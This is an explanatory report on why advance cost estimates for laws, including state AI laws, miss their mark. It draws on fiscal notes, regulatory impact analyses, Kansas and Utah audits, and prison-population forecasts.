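# Estimating the cost of AI laws in advance: why forecasts miss and how to improve them

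## What a cost estimate for a law contains and how its accuracy is judged

Before a law or regulation takes effect, officials often estimate what it will cost the government to enforce and companies to obey. How accurate are those estimates, and how could forecasters improve them? The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) called for no new state money for Colorado's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated that a package of California rules on automated decisions, cybersecurity and privacy risks would directly cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year.

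Both figures could be right, because they cover different people's spending. Colorado's analysts looked at the state budget. The California economists looked mainly at businesses, and found that the state itself would need a one-time $44,625 for web portals to receive companies' filings, plus some staff time each year. Comparing forecasts therefore requires knowing whose spending each one covers. Compliance cost is what the people, firms and public bodies covered by a rule spend to obey it. Enforcement cost is what government spends to write detailed rules, investigate, litigate and punish. Economists call a forecast of either cost made before the law takes effect an ex ante estimate, and the cost measured after the law has been in force the ex post cost.

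### Who writes the estimates, and what they leave out

A fiscal note is a short official estimate, attached to a bill, of its effect on government spending and revenue. Grey and Ching (2026), in *Money (That's What I Want)*, a study for Hawaii's legislature, found that Hawaii was the only state without some form of fiscal note in 2025. *Better Cost Estimates, Better Budgets*, a 2015 survey by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, found that nonpartisan offices wrote the notes in 33 states, while the executive branch or legislators and their committees wrote them in 16 others. Most states that estimated the cost of nearly all significant bills did so when a member introduced the bill, but Connecticut and Massachusetts waited until a committee had approved it. Only 27 states and the District of Columbia regularly revised the note after amendments, so legislators elsewhere could vote on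 an amended bill with an estimate based on an earlier version.

A note that covers only a few years can also miss costs that come later. A 2015 Texas bill loosened the conditions for a business property-tax break, and analysts expected it to cost the state $509,000 in 2016 and close to $100 million a year by 2025. Twelve states and the District of Columbia routinely estimated costs four or more years ahead.

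Fiscal notes usually omit what private firms will spend because the rules for when a note is required are based on government finances. Iowa, for example, requires one when a bill could plausibly change state or local finances by $500,000 a year or by $2.5 million over five years. A bill could cost companies far more than that without affecting public finances. Some states add a line on business. In the Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 276* (2026), on an AI bill, analysts wrote that there could be a "medium" increase in the regulatory burden on residents or businesses, but gave no dollar figure. Utah's legislature uses these notes to balance its budget, which doesn't require an estimate of companies' costs.

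A regulatory impact analysis is an agency's estimate of the costs and benefits of a proposed rule. It usually comes later than a fiscal note, once the statute exists and the agency is working out the detailed duties. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* explains that a federal agency sends its assessment of a significant rule to the White House's regulatory review office with the proposed version and again with the final one. California requires a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment (SRIA) for major rules. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic Assessment* (2024), an agency must prepare one when it expects costs and benefits together to exceed $50 million in the first year, and the state's Department of Finance then reviews it.

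*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) reviews which costs federal analyses of environmental rules typically include. The analyses always included firms' equipment and operating costs and sometimes included legal costs, but they rarely counted the agencies' own monitoring and enforcement costs. This is partly because the same inspectors enforce many rules, so their time is hard to assign to any one rule, and partly because analysts think the government's share of the cost is small. The analyses also left out the costs of diverted management attention, disrupted production and discouraged investment, mostly because the agencies lacked data.

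A reader who wants the full cost of a law therefore needs both documents. When a legislature writes companies' duties directly into a statute, there may be only the fiscal note, which leaves out the companies' costs.

### Compliance cost, step by step

Most estimates of compliance cost are versions of one sum:

*total compliance cost = (firms in scope × share affected × hours per firm × hourly wage) + outside purchases − what the baseline already includes*

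The first two terms give the coverage, which is the number of firms, agencies or systems a rule applies to. Unit cost is the cost for one covered firm or system. The baseline is what would have happened, and what people would have spent, without the law.

Suppose a rule requires companies to document the software they use in hiring. It applies to 1,000 companies, and 40 percent of them use such software, so coverage is 400. Each of the 400 spends 50 hours on the documents at $80 an hour, or $4,000, and pays an outside auditor $2,500, for a unit cost of $6,500. The total is $2.6 million. But 100 of these companies already produce the same documents for a regulator elsewhere and would continue to do so without the rule. Their $650,000 is part of the baseline, so the rule costs $1.95 million.

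Because the terms are multiplied, an error in coverage changes the total by the same proportion. If 80 percent of the companies use hiring software and, as before, a quarter of those already comply, the cost doubles to $3.9 million with the same hours and wages. Such errors are a real concern for software. An analyst can ask a dozen firms how long a task takes, but there is seldom a register of which firms use which program for which decision.

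Deciding what belongs in the baseline takes judgement. Behnke and colleagues counted only the cost of the "regulatory delta", the duties in the California rules that went beyond existing law, and assumed that every business already complied fully with that law. They assigned no economic impact to the package's provisions on insurance companies, reasoning that these only restated existing requirements. This is a defensible way to isolate a rule's effect, but a business that ignored the older law and now has to catch up will spend more than the estimate allows, and will probably blame the new rule for the full cost.

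Fiscal analysts also have to choose a baseline. When Colorado replaced its AI law in 2026, the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) used the state's 2026-27 budget as its baseline, on the assumption that the budget already included the money needed to start carrying out the old law. The estimate therefore leaves out anything agencies were spending to prepare for that law.

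### Enforcement cost

The government's side has a sum of its own:

*enforcement cost = rulemaking + complaints + investigations + litigation + punishment − fines collected*

Rulemaking is the easiest part to predict, since the agency controls the work. For the 2026 law, Colorado's analysts estimated that rulemaking would take 0.4 of a full-time equivalent (FTE, the work of one full-time employee for a year) and $56,286, all in a single year. Later costs depend on how many companies break the law and how many people complain. Suppose an agency receives 200 complaints a year and investigates a tenth of them, at 80 hours each. That is 1,600 hours, or most of one FTE. With 1,000 complaints, it would need five times the staff to investigate the same share, or it would have to drop four in five of those investigations.

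The second outcome is quite likely, and it makes enforcement estimates hard to test. A forecast of low spending can come true simply because the agency did little enforcing, and an agency cannot spend money that the legislature has not given it. The Colorado analysts expected the state's Department of Law to prioritize investigations within its existing resources, and they assumed that companies would obey, so few new cases would reach the courts.

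Punishment can be cheap or very expensive for the state. Under a civil law such as Colorado's, it mostly means fines and court orders, whereas a criminal law can commit a state to years of paying for prison or probation. Fines offset some of the state's costs, but the money doesn't always go to the office that enforces the law. Under the Utah bill, fines would go to a fund for consumer education and training, while funding for enforcement staff would come from a different account. Fines don't count as compliance costs because companies pay them for breaking the law.

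### Measures of accuracy

The simplest test is to divide the estimated cost by the actual cost. If the invented hiring rule, estimated at $1.95 million, turns out to cost $1.3 million, the ratio is 1.5, meaning the estimate was 50 percent too high. Few estimates are exactly right, so researchers usually set a tolerance band around the estimate. Harrington and colleagues called an estimate accurate if the actual cost fell within 25 percent of it in either direction, or within the error bounds that the agency had published. By the first criterion, the $1.95 million estimate would be accurate if the actual cost were between about $1.46 million and $2.44 million. The second criterion favors agencies that publish wide ranges, because a wide enough range will include almost any actual cost.

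A total can also be right by accident. In one hypothetical case from Harrington and colleagues, an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, but 200 plants spend $100,000 each. The $20 million forecast is exactly right, but both of the numbers behind it are off by a factor of two. An agency that reused either number for its next rule would make a large error, so it is worth checking unit cost and coverage separately wherever the data allow.

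A low total cost can also be misleading, because companies that ignore a rule spend little on it. Harrington and colleagues classed such cases as overestimates of total cost, though the forecaster may have correctly estimated the cost of complying. When companies don't comply, the rule's benefits will also have fallen short.

When researchers pool the errors in estimates for many rules, they need to separate bias from scatter. Bias is an average error in one direction, and scatter is how widely the individual errors spread. If a legislature's office always overestimated costs by 20 percent, its forecasts would be biased but very useful, because readers could correct them. An office whose forecasts were double the actual cost for some bills and far below it for others might have no bias, but its figure for any particular bill would be of little use.

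A common test for bias, averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost, can show bias where none exists. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011), a paper from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the example of a rule that is equally likely to cost 50 or 150. The unbiased forecast is 100. The ratio of forecast to actual cost will be 2 half the time and two-thirds the other half, which averages 1⅓ and looks like habitual overestimation. This happens because a low actual cost raises the ratio more than a high one lowers it. In this example, the ratio of actual to forecast cost averages exactly 1.

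Counting how many estimates were too high can also mislead. Suppose that nine rules cost 90 each and a tenth costs 190. A forecaster who estimates the average, 100, for every rule has no bias but overestimates nine of the ten. Simpson argues that regulatory costs probably have this lopsided shape, partly because analysts get totals by multiplying uncertain quantities. If coverage and unit cost are each equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, about 60 percent of the resulting totals lie below the average, and a few lie far above it.

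Simpson tested whether actual costs rose one for one with estimated costs across 18 rules from four countries. The data were consistent with no bias, but the ratio of estimated to actual cost ranged from 0.207 to 11.2. The sample was small, and Simpson chose the rules based on what data were available, so the test cannot settle whether estimates are biased. Still, such a wide spread is hard to reconcile with accurate individual estimates.

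The "actual" cost of a law is also an estimate. After a law takes effect, researchers can observe what companies spend, but not what the same companies would have spent without it. They have to construct that baseline, as the forecaster did, and two careful people can construct it differently. They can also disagree about what counts as a cost. Harrington and colleagues cite two 1998 studies of a low-emission vehicle standard whose ex post figures diverged widely, mainly because they treated indirect costs differently. The evidence is also thin. In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton examined studies of 13 significant EPA rules, found data limitations in all of them, and learned something about a rule's total cost from only a few. Ex post costs still serve as the standard because they are normally better informed than forecasts.

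### Wrong numbers, outdated numbers and blanks

People say that a cost estimate "failed" when they mean three different things, and only one of them is an error in forecasting.

An estimate is wrong if it doesn't match what the law actually costs. Checking this requires measuring the cost of a law that took effect in roughly the form the forecasters priced, and hardly any AI rule has reached that point.

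Other estimates go out of date because lawmakers or regulators change the text. California's privacy regulator narrowed its rules in May 2025, and its ten-year estimate of business costs fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations*, 2025). The estimate was unstable, but the drop is not evidence that the first figure was wrong for the original rules. In an extreme case, Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's first AI law weeks before the original was due to start on June 30, 2026. The original will not take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026), so nobody will learn what it would have cost.

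The problem is older than AI. Harrington and colleagues listed changes made after the estimate as one reason federal agencies had overstated costs. California has a partial remedy. The California Department of Finance (2024) reminded the privacy regulator that if significant changes to the rules had economic impacts missing from the original assessment, the regulator had to report the revised figures on a standard form before the rules could go for final legal review.

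Some items in a cost estimate have no number. Analysts in Colorado wrote in both 2024 and 2026 that they could not estimate the revenue from civil penalties, which run up to $20,000 per violation, because the number of cases and the size of the penalties were too uncertain. Analysts in Utah described fine revenue as an "unknown amount". In a summary table, an unknown is easily mistaken for zero. The phrase "no appropriation required" can be misread in the same way. It means that legislators need not vote new money, but agencies may still do the work with existing staff by giving up other work. None of the measures of accuracy can be applied to a missing estimate, so these items drop out of studies that compare forecasts with outcomes, and the record of official forecasting looks more complete than it is.

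## Kansas fiscal notes checked against actual costs

The most direct way to check a fiscal note is to compare it with what the law actually cost a few years later. The Kansas Legislative Division of Post Audit's *Evaluating Whether Fiscal Notes Include Accurate and Reasonable Estimates* (2023) does this for ten bills that became law in 2018 and 2019, early enough for the costs to appear in agencies' accounting records. The auditors counted a note as accurate if it came within 20 percent of the actual cost or within a few thousand dollars of it. Seven of the ten notes were inaccurate by that standard.

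The auditors also chose ten bills from 2021 and 2022 that did not become law. These bills had no actual costs to compare with the estimates, so the auditors could only judge whether the agencies' estimating methods were sensible.

### Seven days to write a note

Kansas law gives the Division of the Budget seven days from a bill's first reading to issue a fiscal note. The division asks each affected agency for an estimate and turns the replies into a note. Its ten analysts issued about 600 notes a session between 2018 and 2022, so they mostly checked whether an agency's figures looked reasonable. A second reader looked for typos but did not compare the note with the agency's supporting documents. Agencies gave dollar figures for the current fiscal year and the next one, and could describe any later effects in words.

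A Kansas fiscal note must be finished within seven days, and the people who supply the numbers get less time. The League of Kansas Municipalities, which responds on behalf of cities, wrote in its reply to the audit that it usually had 48 hours or less, and that a request could arrive on a Friday with a Sunday deadline. Estimates for cities, counties and school districts generally contain no dollar figure because there are too many local governments to ask in a week.

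The pace has not eased since. According to States Newsroom's *Kansas Republicans flout fiscal notes in rush to pass costly, contentious bills* (2026), legislators introduced more than 60 bills on the busiest days of the 2026 session, and each analyst at times had 20 to 30 notes in progress. When a committee schedules a hearing before a note is ready, the division sends a standard message that it expects a fiscal impact and will supply the figure later.

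### What the ten laws cost

The table gives the auditors' figures for each law's first fiscal year, with spending and revenue combined. A minus sign means a net gain for the state.

| Bill | What it did | Estimate | Actual | Main reason for the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 SB 256 | Named a stretch of memorial highway | −$1,500 | −$2,500 | Counted as accurate |
| 2018 HB 2232 | Allowed electronic monitoring in care-home rooms | $69,000 | $72,000 | Counted as accurate |
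| 2018 HB 2577 | Set up a fee fund for chemical-response training | $0 | $15,000 | Counted as accurate |
| 2018 HB 2496 | Joined a multistate nurse-licensing compact | $660,000 | −$11,000 | Amendment |
| 2018 HB 2579 | Let wrongfully imprisoned people claim damages | $4,200,000 | $1,354,000 | Amendment |
| 2019 SB 77 | Required referral to services for children with problem sexual behavior | $214,000 | $0 | Amendment |
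| 2019 SB 187 | Raised permit fees for oversized vehicles | $1,400,000 | −$2,512,000 | Amendment |
| 2019 SB 211 | Created a youth suicide prevention coordinator | $101,000 | $38,000 | Post filled part-time |
| 2019 HB 2044 | Created a tax credit for buying from employers of people with disabilities | $2,587,000 | $771,000 | Few people claimed it |
| 2018 HB 2511 | Made commercial driver's licenses last five years instead of four | $133,000 | $310,000 | Agency averaged the cost |

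The auditors reported that actual costs ranged from 279 percent below the estimate to 133 percent above it. The 279 percent figure exceeds 100 percent because SB 187 was forecast to have a net cost of $1.4 million but left the state $2.5 million ahead for the year, a difference of $3.9 million. HB 2511, at the other end of the range, cost a little over twice its estimate, but the amount involved was only $177,000.

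The count of seven misses does not depend on the auditors' exact threshold. The most accurate of the seven estimates, for SB 211, was off by 62 percent, so the 25 percent band that Harrington and colleagues applied to federal rules would give the same count. If anything, the auditors were lenient, since they did not count HB 2577 as a miss even though it was estimated to cost nothing and cost $15,000. Six of the seven misses were overestimates.

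The auditors warned that their sample was too small to support conclusions about fiscal notes in general. They picked the bills by hand to get a mix of agencies, sizes and subjects, and deliberately included both amended and unamended bills. The four amended bills therefore show what an amendment can do to an estimate, but not how often this happens. No agency the auditors talked to kept statistics on amendments, though the auditors' own reading of bills suggested that amendments were very common.

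### Bills that changed after the note

The forecast for SB 187 showed a net cost even though the bill raised fees, because the original effective date left a six-month gap in which the Department of Transportation would have collected no permit fees. Legislators closed the gap, and the fees kept coming in. HB 2579 at first set no limit on attorneys' fees for wrongfully imprisoned people who claimed damages. Amendments generally limited the fees to $25,000 and lowered the damages a claimant could receive each year. SB 77 first required the state to provide services to the children directly, but the final version required only referrals. The Board of Nursing stood to lose license fees under the nursing bill until an amendment raised the fees. The board also received a large grant for computer upgrades and training that the note had not included.

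In its reply to the audit, the Division of the Budget objected to using these four notes, arguing that a note can't validly be compared with a bill that has since been amended. The objection seems right if the goal is to test the forecasters. The four notes are outdated rather than wrong, and without them, three of the remaining six notes were accurate. But the audit doesn't establish that the four would have been accurate for the original bills, since nobody can observe what those versions would have cost. The $4.2 million estimate for HB 2579 may have been too high even without the limits on damages and fees.

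Kansas law doesn't require a fiscal note to be updated after a bill is amended, even though legislators vote on the amended version. Legislators request an updated note only six or seven times a session, and the division sends it just to the member who asked. Some agency estimates also circulate. For example, the Department of Revenue re-estimates bills in its field after each amendment and shares the figures with the division and the legislature's research staff. The staff may pass on agencies' new figures but don't check their accuracy.

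All four amendments made the bill cheaper for the state. The audit has no evidence on why, but a high estimate may sometimes prompt legislators to cut a bill's cost. In that case the note was useful, even though it will count as an error when later compared with the actual cost.

Kansas was in the minority of states that did not update fiscal notes when bills were amended, so the auditors asked officials in Nebraska and North Dakota how they update theirs. Both states wait until an amended bill moves to the next stage of debate. Nebraska's analysts then have two or three days to revise the note, and North Dakota's have one. North Dakota also requires notes and updates only where the effect is at least $5,000. Its seven analysts wrote about 250 notes in 2023 and updated about 150 of them.

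Nebraska is the more useful comparison because its staff is about the same size as Kansas's. In 2023, its nine analysts produced about 800 notes and updated 300 to 400 of them. That is more than 120 documents per analyst, against about 60 in Kansas. The Nebraska analysts also wrote their own opinion of each agency's estimate. Nebraska's legislature has a single chamber, so bills have fewer chances to be amended. The Kansas budget director, Adam Proffitt, has said that the division would need more staff to track amendments. The Nebraska figures make that less obvious, although a note may not take the same work in both states.

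In 2026, a legislator used the seven-in-ten figure to argue for ignoring notes. States Newsroom reported that Representative Kristey Williams, a Republican, cited it in a House committee that was about to pass a bill moving local elections to even-numbered years. The note on that bill contained no estimate because the committee had held its hearing five days after the bill was introduced. The day before Williams spoke, Andy Brienzo, who supervised the audit, had told another committee that the process was generally good and that notes went wrong because of later events. In the same session, legislators added rules on bathroom use in government buildings to a separate bill and passed it with no estimate of what local governments would spend.

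### Misses on bills that legislators left alone

For the six bills without a substantive amendment, the notes forecast a combined cost of $2.9 million, and the laws cost $1.2 million. The forecast for one bill, the tax credit in HB 2044, was too high by more than the whole difference.

The Department of Revenue had to guess how many taxpayers would claim a credit that had never existed. It assumed $11.3 million a year in qualifying purchases, which would cost the state $1.7 million in revenue, part of the total estimate. Fewer than five taxpayers claimed the credit. This was an error in coverage, which a survey of firms' costs would not have caught. The department also spent less than planned on administration, partly because a contract for computer services fell through. According to the Division of the Budget, the department had stated in the note that it lacked historical data and was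 reporting the largest possible effect. That is more candid than giving a guess without explanation, but readers can easily mistake a maximum listed among estimates for a forecast.

Missouri has also had trouble estimating the cost of tax credits. Berg (2010) reported in *Audit cites inaccurate fiscal notes, lack of controls* that the state auditor had named inaccurate projections as one source of problems with the credits.

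The fiscal note for SB 211 overestimated the cost because it budgeted for a full-time coordinator in the attorney general's office, and after the law passed the office at first hired someone part-time. The state saved $63,000 that year but got fewer hours of work from the coordinator than legislators had voted for.

The auditors attributed only one miss, on HB 2511, to an agency's method. The Department of Revenue estimated the effect of longer-lasting licenses over 20 years and divided it evenly, which gave $133,000 a year. Costs appear to be higher in the early years, and the first year came to $310,000. The Division of the Budget treated the 20-year total as accurate, but the auditors, who had one year of actual costs, wrote only that the method was probably reasonable for the long term. Even if the total is right, a legislature balancing next year's budget needs the first-year figure.

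The three accurate notes were for narrow bills that required an agency to do work similar to what it had done before. SB 256 required the Department of Transportation, which already knew what highway signs cost, to put up two of them.

An earlier audit found much the same causes. The Kansas Legislative Division of Post Audit's *Fiscal Notes* (2010) covered eight notes on enacted bills and gave a reason for the gap in each case. In three, the legislature or governor changed the program's scope or funding after the note was written. In another three, participation was unpredictable, though in one of them the agency also overlooked information it should have had. In the last two, the agency itself changed the program.

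### Ten bills that died

For the bills that did not become law, the auditors compared the agencies' work with six practices that the US Government Accountability Office recommends, such as considering alternative assumptions and having a second person review the estimate. They judged seven notes reasonable and three unreasonable. This is a weaker test than a comparison with actual costs, because a careful method can still give a wrong number, as happened with the licenses.

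One of the three notes concerned SB 469, which would have opened food assistance to people with felony drug convictions. The Department for Children and Families expected fewer than 50 new cases a month, based on how many applicants it had been rejecting for such convictions. The auditors calculated that if everyone rejected in 2019 and 2020 reapplied within six months, there would be 125 a month. Others had probably never applied because they knew they would be refused, so they were missing from the department's records. The department replied that its estimate would have been $0 either way because existing staff could absorb the work, but the auditors did not know whether that was true.

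The note on SB 516, a sales tax exemption for hygiene products, had errors in both directions. The Department of Revenue assumed that Kansans spent $70 to $100 a year on the exempt personal-care items, but national estimates put women's spending on feminine hygiene products alone at about $240. The department also assumed too many births when estimating diaper spending.

The third failure happened at the Division of the Budget. HB 2241 would have required health insurers to cover certain breast examinations, and the state insurance department had warned that the state might have to help pay for them. The published note left out the warning and put the cost at $122,000. Nebraska's note on a similar bill had put the cost at $6 million a year. The division told the auditors that leaving out the warning was probably a mistake.

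### Utah's follow-ups

Utah has checked its notes for longer than Kansas, but its first attempt ran into a more basic problem, a lack of adequate records. *A Limited Review of Fiscal Note Accountability* (2007), from the Utah Office of the Legislative Auditor General, followed up 27 notes on bills from 2005 and found adequate records of spending or revenue for only eight. Agencies often put the money into their general budgets, where nobody could trace it to a particular law. One agency had forecast $10 million in extra revenue from closing a legal loophole, but told the auditors it couldn't identify how much had come in.

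Where records existed, misjudged participation was again a source of error. Analysts expected a scholarship program for students with special needs to serve 650 students in its first year and 875 in its second, but just under 110 took part. Another agency asked for four more staff to process 110,000 license notices, then reported processing 115,900 with two.

A third bill raised a permit fee to pay for more enforcement. The fiscal note forecast $246,000 in extra spending, and the agency spent an extra $253,700, which exactly equaled its extra fee revenue. The close match therefore shows that analysts predicted the fees well, but it is little evidence of how much money the enforcement needed.

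Utah's legislative fiscal analysts now follow up every year, a practice the state wrote into law in 2021. Jardine (2014), in *EAC Report*, gave budget-accuracy ratings for 123 selected notes and budget items, with 84 green, 14 yellow and 25 red. These results look better than Kansas's, but the two states' scores are not comparable. Utah's list includes ordinary budget items as well as notes, and for many items the analysts compare spending with the amount legislators finally approved. That comparison removes most of the errors that amendments cause, and it makes the test easier to pass, since an agency with a fixed sum tends to spend it.

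The Utah State Legislature's *Fiscal Note and Budget Item Follow-Up Report* (2019) gives an example of an overestimate. The state's liquor agency received $1,065,900 for credit card fees, an estimate based on several years in which the fees had grown by 12 to 15 percent a year. Growth then slowed, a new bank contract lowered the rates, and the fees came to $484,000. The agency spent the remaining $581,900 on product delivery, a mobile app and a store paging system.

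## Prison-population forecasts and the cost of sentencing laws

Auditors in Kansas and Utah could check only small samples of fiscal notes, and Utah's agencies often could not trace the money. Prison forecasts can be tested better because states count their prisoners constantly, and several have published forecasts of that count for years. Prisons are also where the enforcement cost of a law can grow largest, because lengthening a sentence today commits the state to spend money years later.

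### Admissions multiplied by time served

If courts send 200 burglars to prison each year and each serves two years, about 400 burglars will be in prison at any time. Every prison forecast builds on this relation. The criminologist Alfred Blumstein, in *The Impact of Changes in Sentencing Policy on Prison Populations*, splits admissions into two terms, which gives:

*prison places needed = convictions per year × share of them that lead to prison × average years served*

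To estimate the effect of a new law, an analyst projects the prison population twice. The first projection, the baseline, assumes that current law stays in force. For the second, the analyst identifies the cases the new law covers, adjusts the share sent to prison or the years served to match it, and judges how far the courts will comply. The difference between the two projections is the law's estimated effect, and multiplying it by the yearly cost of holding a prisoner gives the cost to the prison system.

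Suppose that a state convicts 400 burglars a year, sends half of them to prison and holds each for two years. One bill would raise the time served to three years. Another would keep it at two years but send 300 of the 400 to prison. The table shows how many burglars would be in prison under each bill if it applied to everyone admitted from the start of year 1.

| End of year | Current law | Three years served instead of two | 300 admissions instead of 200 |
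| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 500 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| 3 | 400 | 600 | 600 |
| 4 | 400 | 600 | 600 |

Each bill eventually adds 200 prisoners, which costs $10 million a year at $50,000 per prisoner. But the bill that lengthens sentences costs nothing for the first two years, because the burglars it affects would have been in prison then anyway. A fiscal note covering only those years would put its cost at zero.

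Official models do the same arithmetic for many offenses at once, usually by simulation. These simulations follow imaginary offenders month by month as they enter prison, leave on parole and sometimes return. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's simulation also allows for delay, according to its *Report on the Calculation of Corrections Impact Statements* (2023). A harsher penalty usually applies only to people who commit the crime after the law takes effect, and the police and courts then need time to catch and try them. The commission also raises or lowers the number of convictions each year in line with the state's official forecasts.

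### How judges and prosecutors respond

The hardest input to estimate is how people in the courts will respond to the new law. Blumstein describes a 1976 Pennsylvania bill that would have set minimum prison terms for repeat offenders in ten kinds of felony, from burglary to murder. The minimum would have been one year for a person with one earlier conviction and two years for those with more, plus a year if the offender used a gun.

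If judges imposed the minimum in every case, the state's prison population would rise by about 50 percent at its peak. If they lengthened only prison sentences shorter than the minimum and still granted probation to everyone who would have received it before, the rise would be about 10 percent. Most of the difference came from people convicted of lesser felonies, especially burglary. In the first scenario, the number of burglars entering state prison each year would rise from 685 to 1,626.

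The bill allowed judges to set the minimum aside when they found mitigating circumstances, and Blumstein thought most judges probably would for at least a sizable fraction of the people they had been putting on probation. The researchers also described a response they did not calculate, in which judges would switch people from short prison terms to probation to avoid the longer minimum. This would have kept some people out of prison, contrary to the bill's purpose. Prosecutors can also avoid a minimum by charging a related offense that doesn't carry one.

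When Virginia's analysts estimate the cost of a mandatory minimum, they assume that everyone who would have received less will receive exactly the minimum, and that longer sentences will not change. This rule is easy to apply in the 24 to 48 hours that the commission usually has, and it spares analysts from guessing at judges' motives. But the Pennsylvania figures suggest that it produces estimates closer to an upper limit than a best guess, at least where judges have discretion.

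### Accuracy over two years

Short-term forecasts of the total prison population have been accurate. The US General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs for Congress, recorded average errors of 1.4 percent for federal prison projections and 2 percent for another forecaster's in the early 1990s.

Oregon's record covers a longer period. The Oregon Office of Economic Analysis' *Historical Forecast Error* (2019) compares ten forecasts, each made in October of an odd-numbered year, with the actual number of prisoners 21 months later.

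| Forecast made | Forecast | Actual | Actual compared with forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 1999 | 10,864 | 10,694 | −1.6% |
| October 2001 | 11,563 | 12,003 | +3.8% |
| October 2003 | 13,178 | 12,875 | −2.3% |
| October 2005 | 13,657 | 13,498 | −1.2% |
| October 2007 | 13,866 | 13,926 | +0.4% |
| October 2009 | 14,352 | 14,073 | −1.9% |
| October 2011 | 14,592 | 14,577 | −0.1% |
| October 2013 | 14,251 | 14,706 | +3.2% |
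| October 2015 | 14,778 | 14,742 | −0.2% |
| October 2017 | 14,700 | 14,753 | +0.4% |

The errors average to zero, so the forecasts have no visible bias, and the typical miss was about 1.5 percent. All ten forecasts would easily pass the 20 percent test that the Kansas auditors applied to fiscal notes.

However, the office understated its own uncertainty. It published a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 2.1 percent, which it described as two standard deviations of its past errors, but 2.1 percent is only one standard deviation of the errors in its table. Three of the ten errors fall outside that interval, while a 95 percent interval should miss about one time in twenty. The interval was therefore poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probability did not match how often the errors fell within it. An interval of two standard deviations, about plus or minus 4 percent, would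 have contained all ten.

Forecasts this short do well because the prison population changes slowly. Many of next year's prisoners are already in prison, and the authorities know their sentences. Even a major new law takes time to affect the population. Oregon passed a ballot measure on sentencing in 2008, but the count in July 2009 was still within 0.4 percent of the office's 2007 forecast, probably because few people had yet served any extra time.

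### Accuracy over five or six years

Errors grow when forecasters look further ahead. Wicksall (2004), in *Prison Population Projections*, a review for the Michigan Senate's fiscal agency, found that the state's projections missed by an average of 1.2 percent in the first year and 5.4 percent in the fifth. Most of the misses were overestimates, partly by choice, because a new prison took up to three years to build and the corrections department preferred having spare beds to running out. Wicksall notes that a 5 percent error came to about 2,400 prisoners, slightly more than two average Michigan prisons could hold.

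California's forecasts were much worse. The California State Auditor's *Department of Corrections* (2005) compared a decade of projections with the actual counts. The average error was under 5 percent for the first two years and almost 30 percent by the sixth. In fall 1995 the corrections department forecast more than 232,000 inmates for 2001, but the state had 161,000 that year. In 1995 and 1996 the department asked for money to build new prisons, and the legislature refused. If the legislature had agreed to build for the 1995 forecast, the state would have paid for tens of thousands of unneeded beds.

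Beyond the third year, the department's forecasts were less accurate than assuming that the number of inmates would never change, even though its model had more than 50 variables. For over half of those variables, staff adjusted the previous values based on experience instead of estimating new ones from the data. The auditor's statistical expert couldn't establish whether the method was valid because nobody had fully documented it.

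California had recently passed its "three strikes" law, which imposed much longer sentences on repeat offenders, and in fall 1996 the forecasters made a large adjustment to how their model handled it. A department official argued that projections made before the adjustment should not count. The auditor excluded them and still found an average error of 25 percent in the sixth year, so the early handling of three strikes explains only a small part of the problem. However, the original six-year figure is based on only five projections, all from the second half of the 1990s. They probably share the same mistaken assumptions about growth, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the method would be in another decade.

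Small errors in the forecast growth rate compound. If a forecaster expects the population to grow by 5 percent a year and it stays flat, the forecast will be 5 percent too high after one year and 34 percent too high after six. Legislators, police, prosecutors and parole boards also have more time to change what they do over a longer period. Blumstein and colleagues projected Pennsylvania's prison population by assuming that sentencing practice would stay as it was in the early 1970s, but sentences grew longer later in the decade.

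Changes like these can make even a short-range forecast inaccurate. In spring 2004, a senior California official ordered the forecasters to include the expected savings from parole reforms, although officials were still changing the rules on who would qualify. The manager of the forecasting unit objected in writing that this compromised the integrity of the process. The resulting forecast predicted that the population would fall to 157,000 by June 2005. The reforms did not go ahead as planned, and a new police chief in Los Angeles changed the city's approach to policing, which sent more people to prison. By September 2004 the state had more than 165,000 inmates, some of them in temporary beds in gymnasiums and dayrooms. The error was about 4 percent after a year and a half, one of the department's worst at that range in ten years.

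### Forecasts that a new law overtakes

Michigan's forecast, by contrast, was too high. In December 2002 the state's corrections department forecast that it would run out of beds by the fall of 2003. Officials responded by moving up parole dates and sending fewer parole violators back to prison. In early 2003 the state also dropped mandatory minimum sentences for drug offenders, which made some first-time, nonviolent prisoners immediately eligible for parole. The prison population fell in 2003, its first full-year decline since 1983. The 2002 projection exceeded the actual count by 8.4 percent in its second year and 13.5 percent in its third.

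That projection was outdated rather than wrong, like the Kansas notes on bills that legislators amended. The Michigan model assumes no change in law, policy or judicial practice, and officials changed policy in response to the projection. The 2003 and 2004 projections are harder to excuse because the department already knew about the new policies. It doubted that short-term measures would last and forecast a return to growth. By August 2004 the state had about 700 fewer prisoners than the department had projected at the start of that year.

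Oregon's analysts dealt with the same problem by restricting what they scored. They measured each forecast only to the end of the state's two-year budget period, because sentencing laws had changed so often that a longer comparison would overstate the method's error. They also started the record in 1999 to leave out the phase-in of Measure 11, a 1995 sentencing law whose effects had forced large downward revisions. Both choices make sense for judging the baseline method. But legislators voting on a sentencing bill want to know how well analysts predict the effect of a new law, and Oregon's good record leaves out Measure 11, the most informative case.

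A forecast can be accurate about the total prison population and still be wrong about a law's effect. A 2 percent error in Oregon's recent forecasts is about 300 prisoners. If a law adds 200, an analyst could misjudge its effect completely and nobody would see the mistake in the total. Blumstein thought even the 10 percent increase in the milder Pennsylvania estimate was within the range of forecasting error. He suggested a more direct test, in which researchers estimate the effect of a major sentencing policy that a state has already adopted, using only the data available beforehand, and compare the estimate with what happened.

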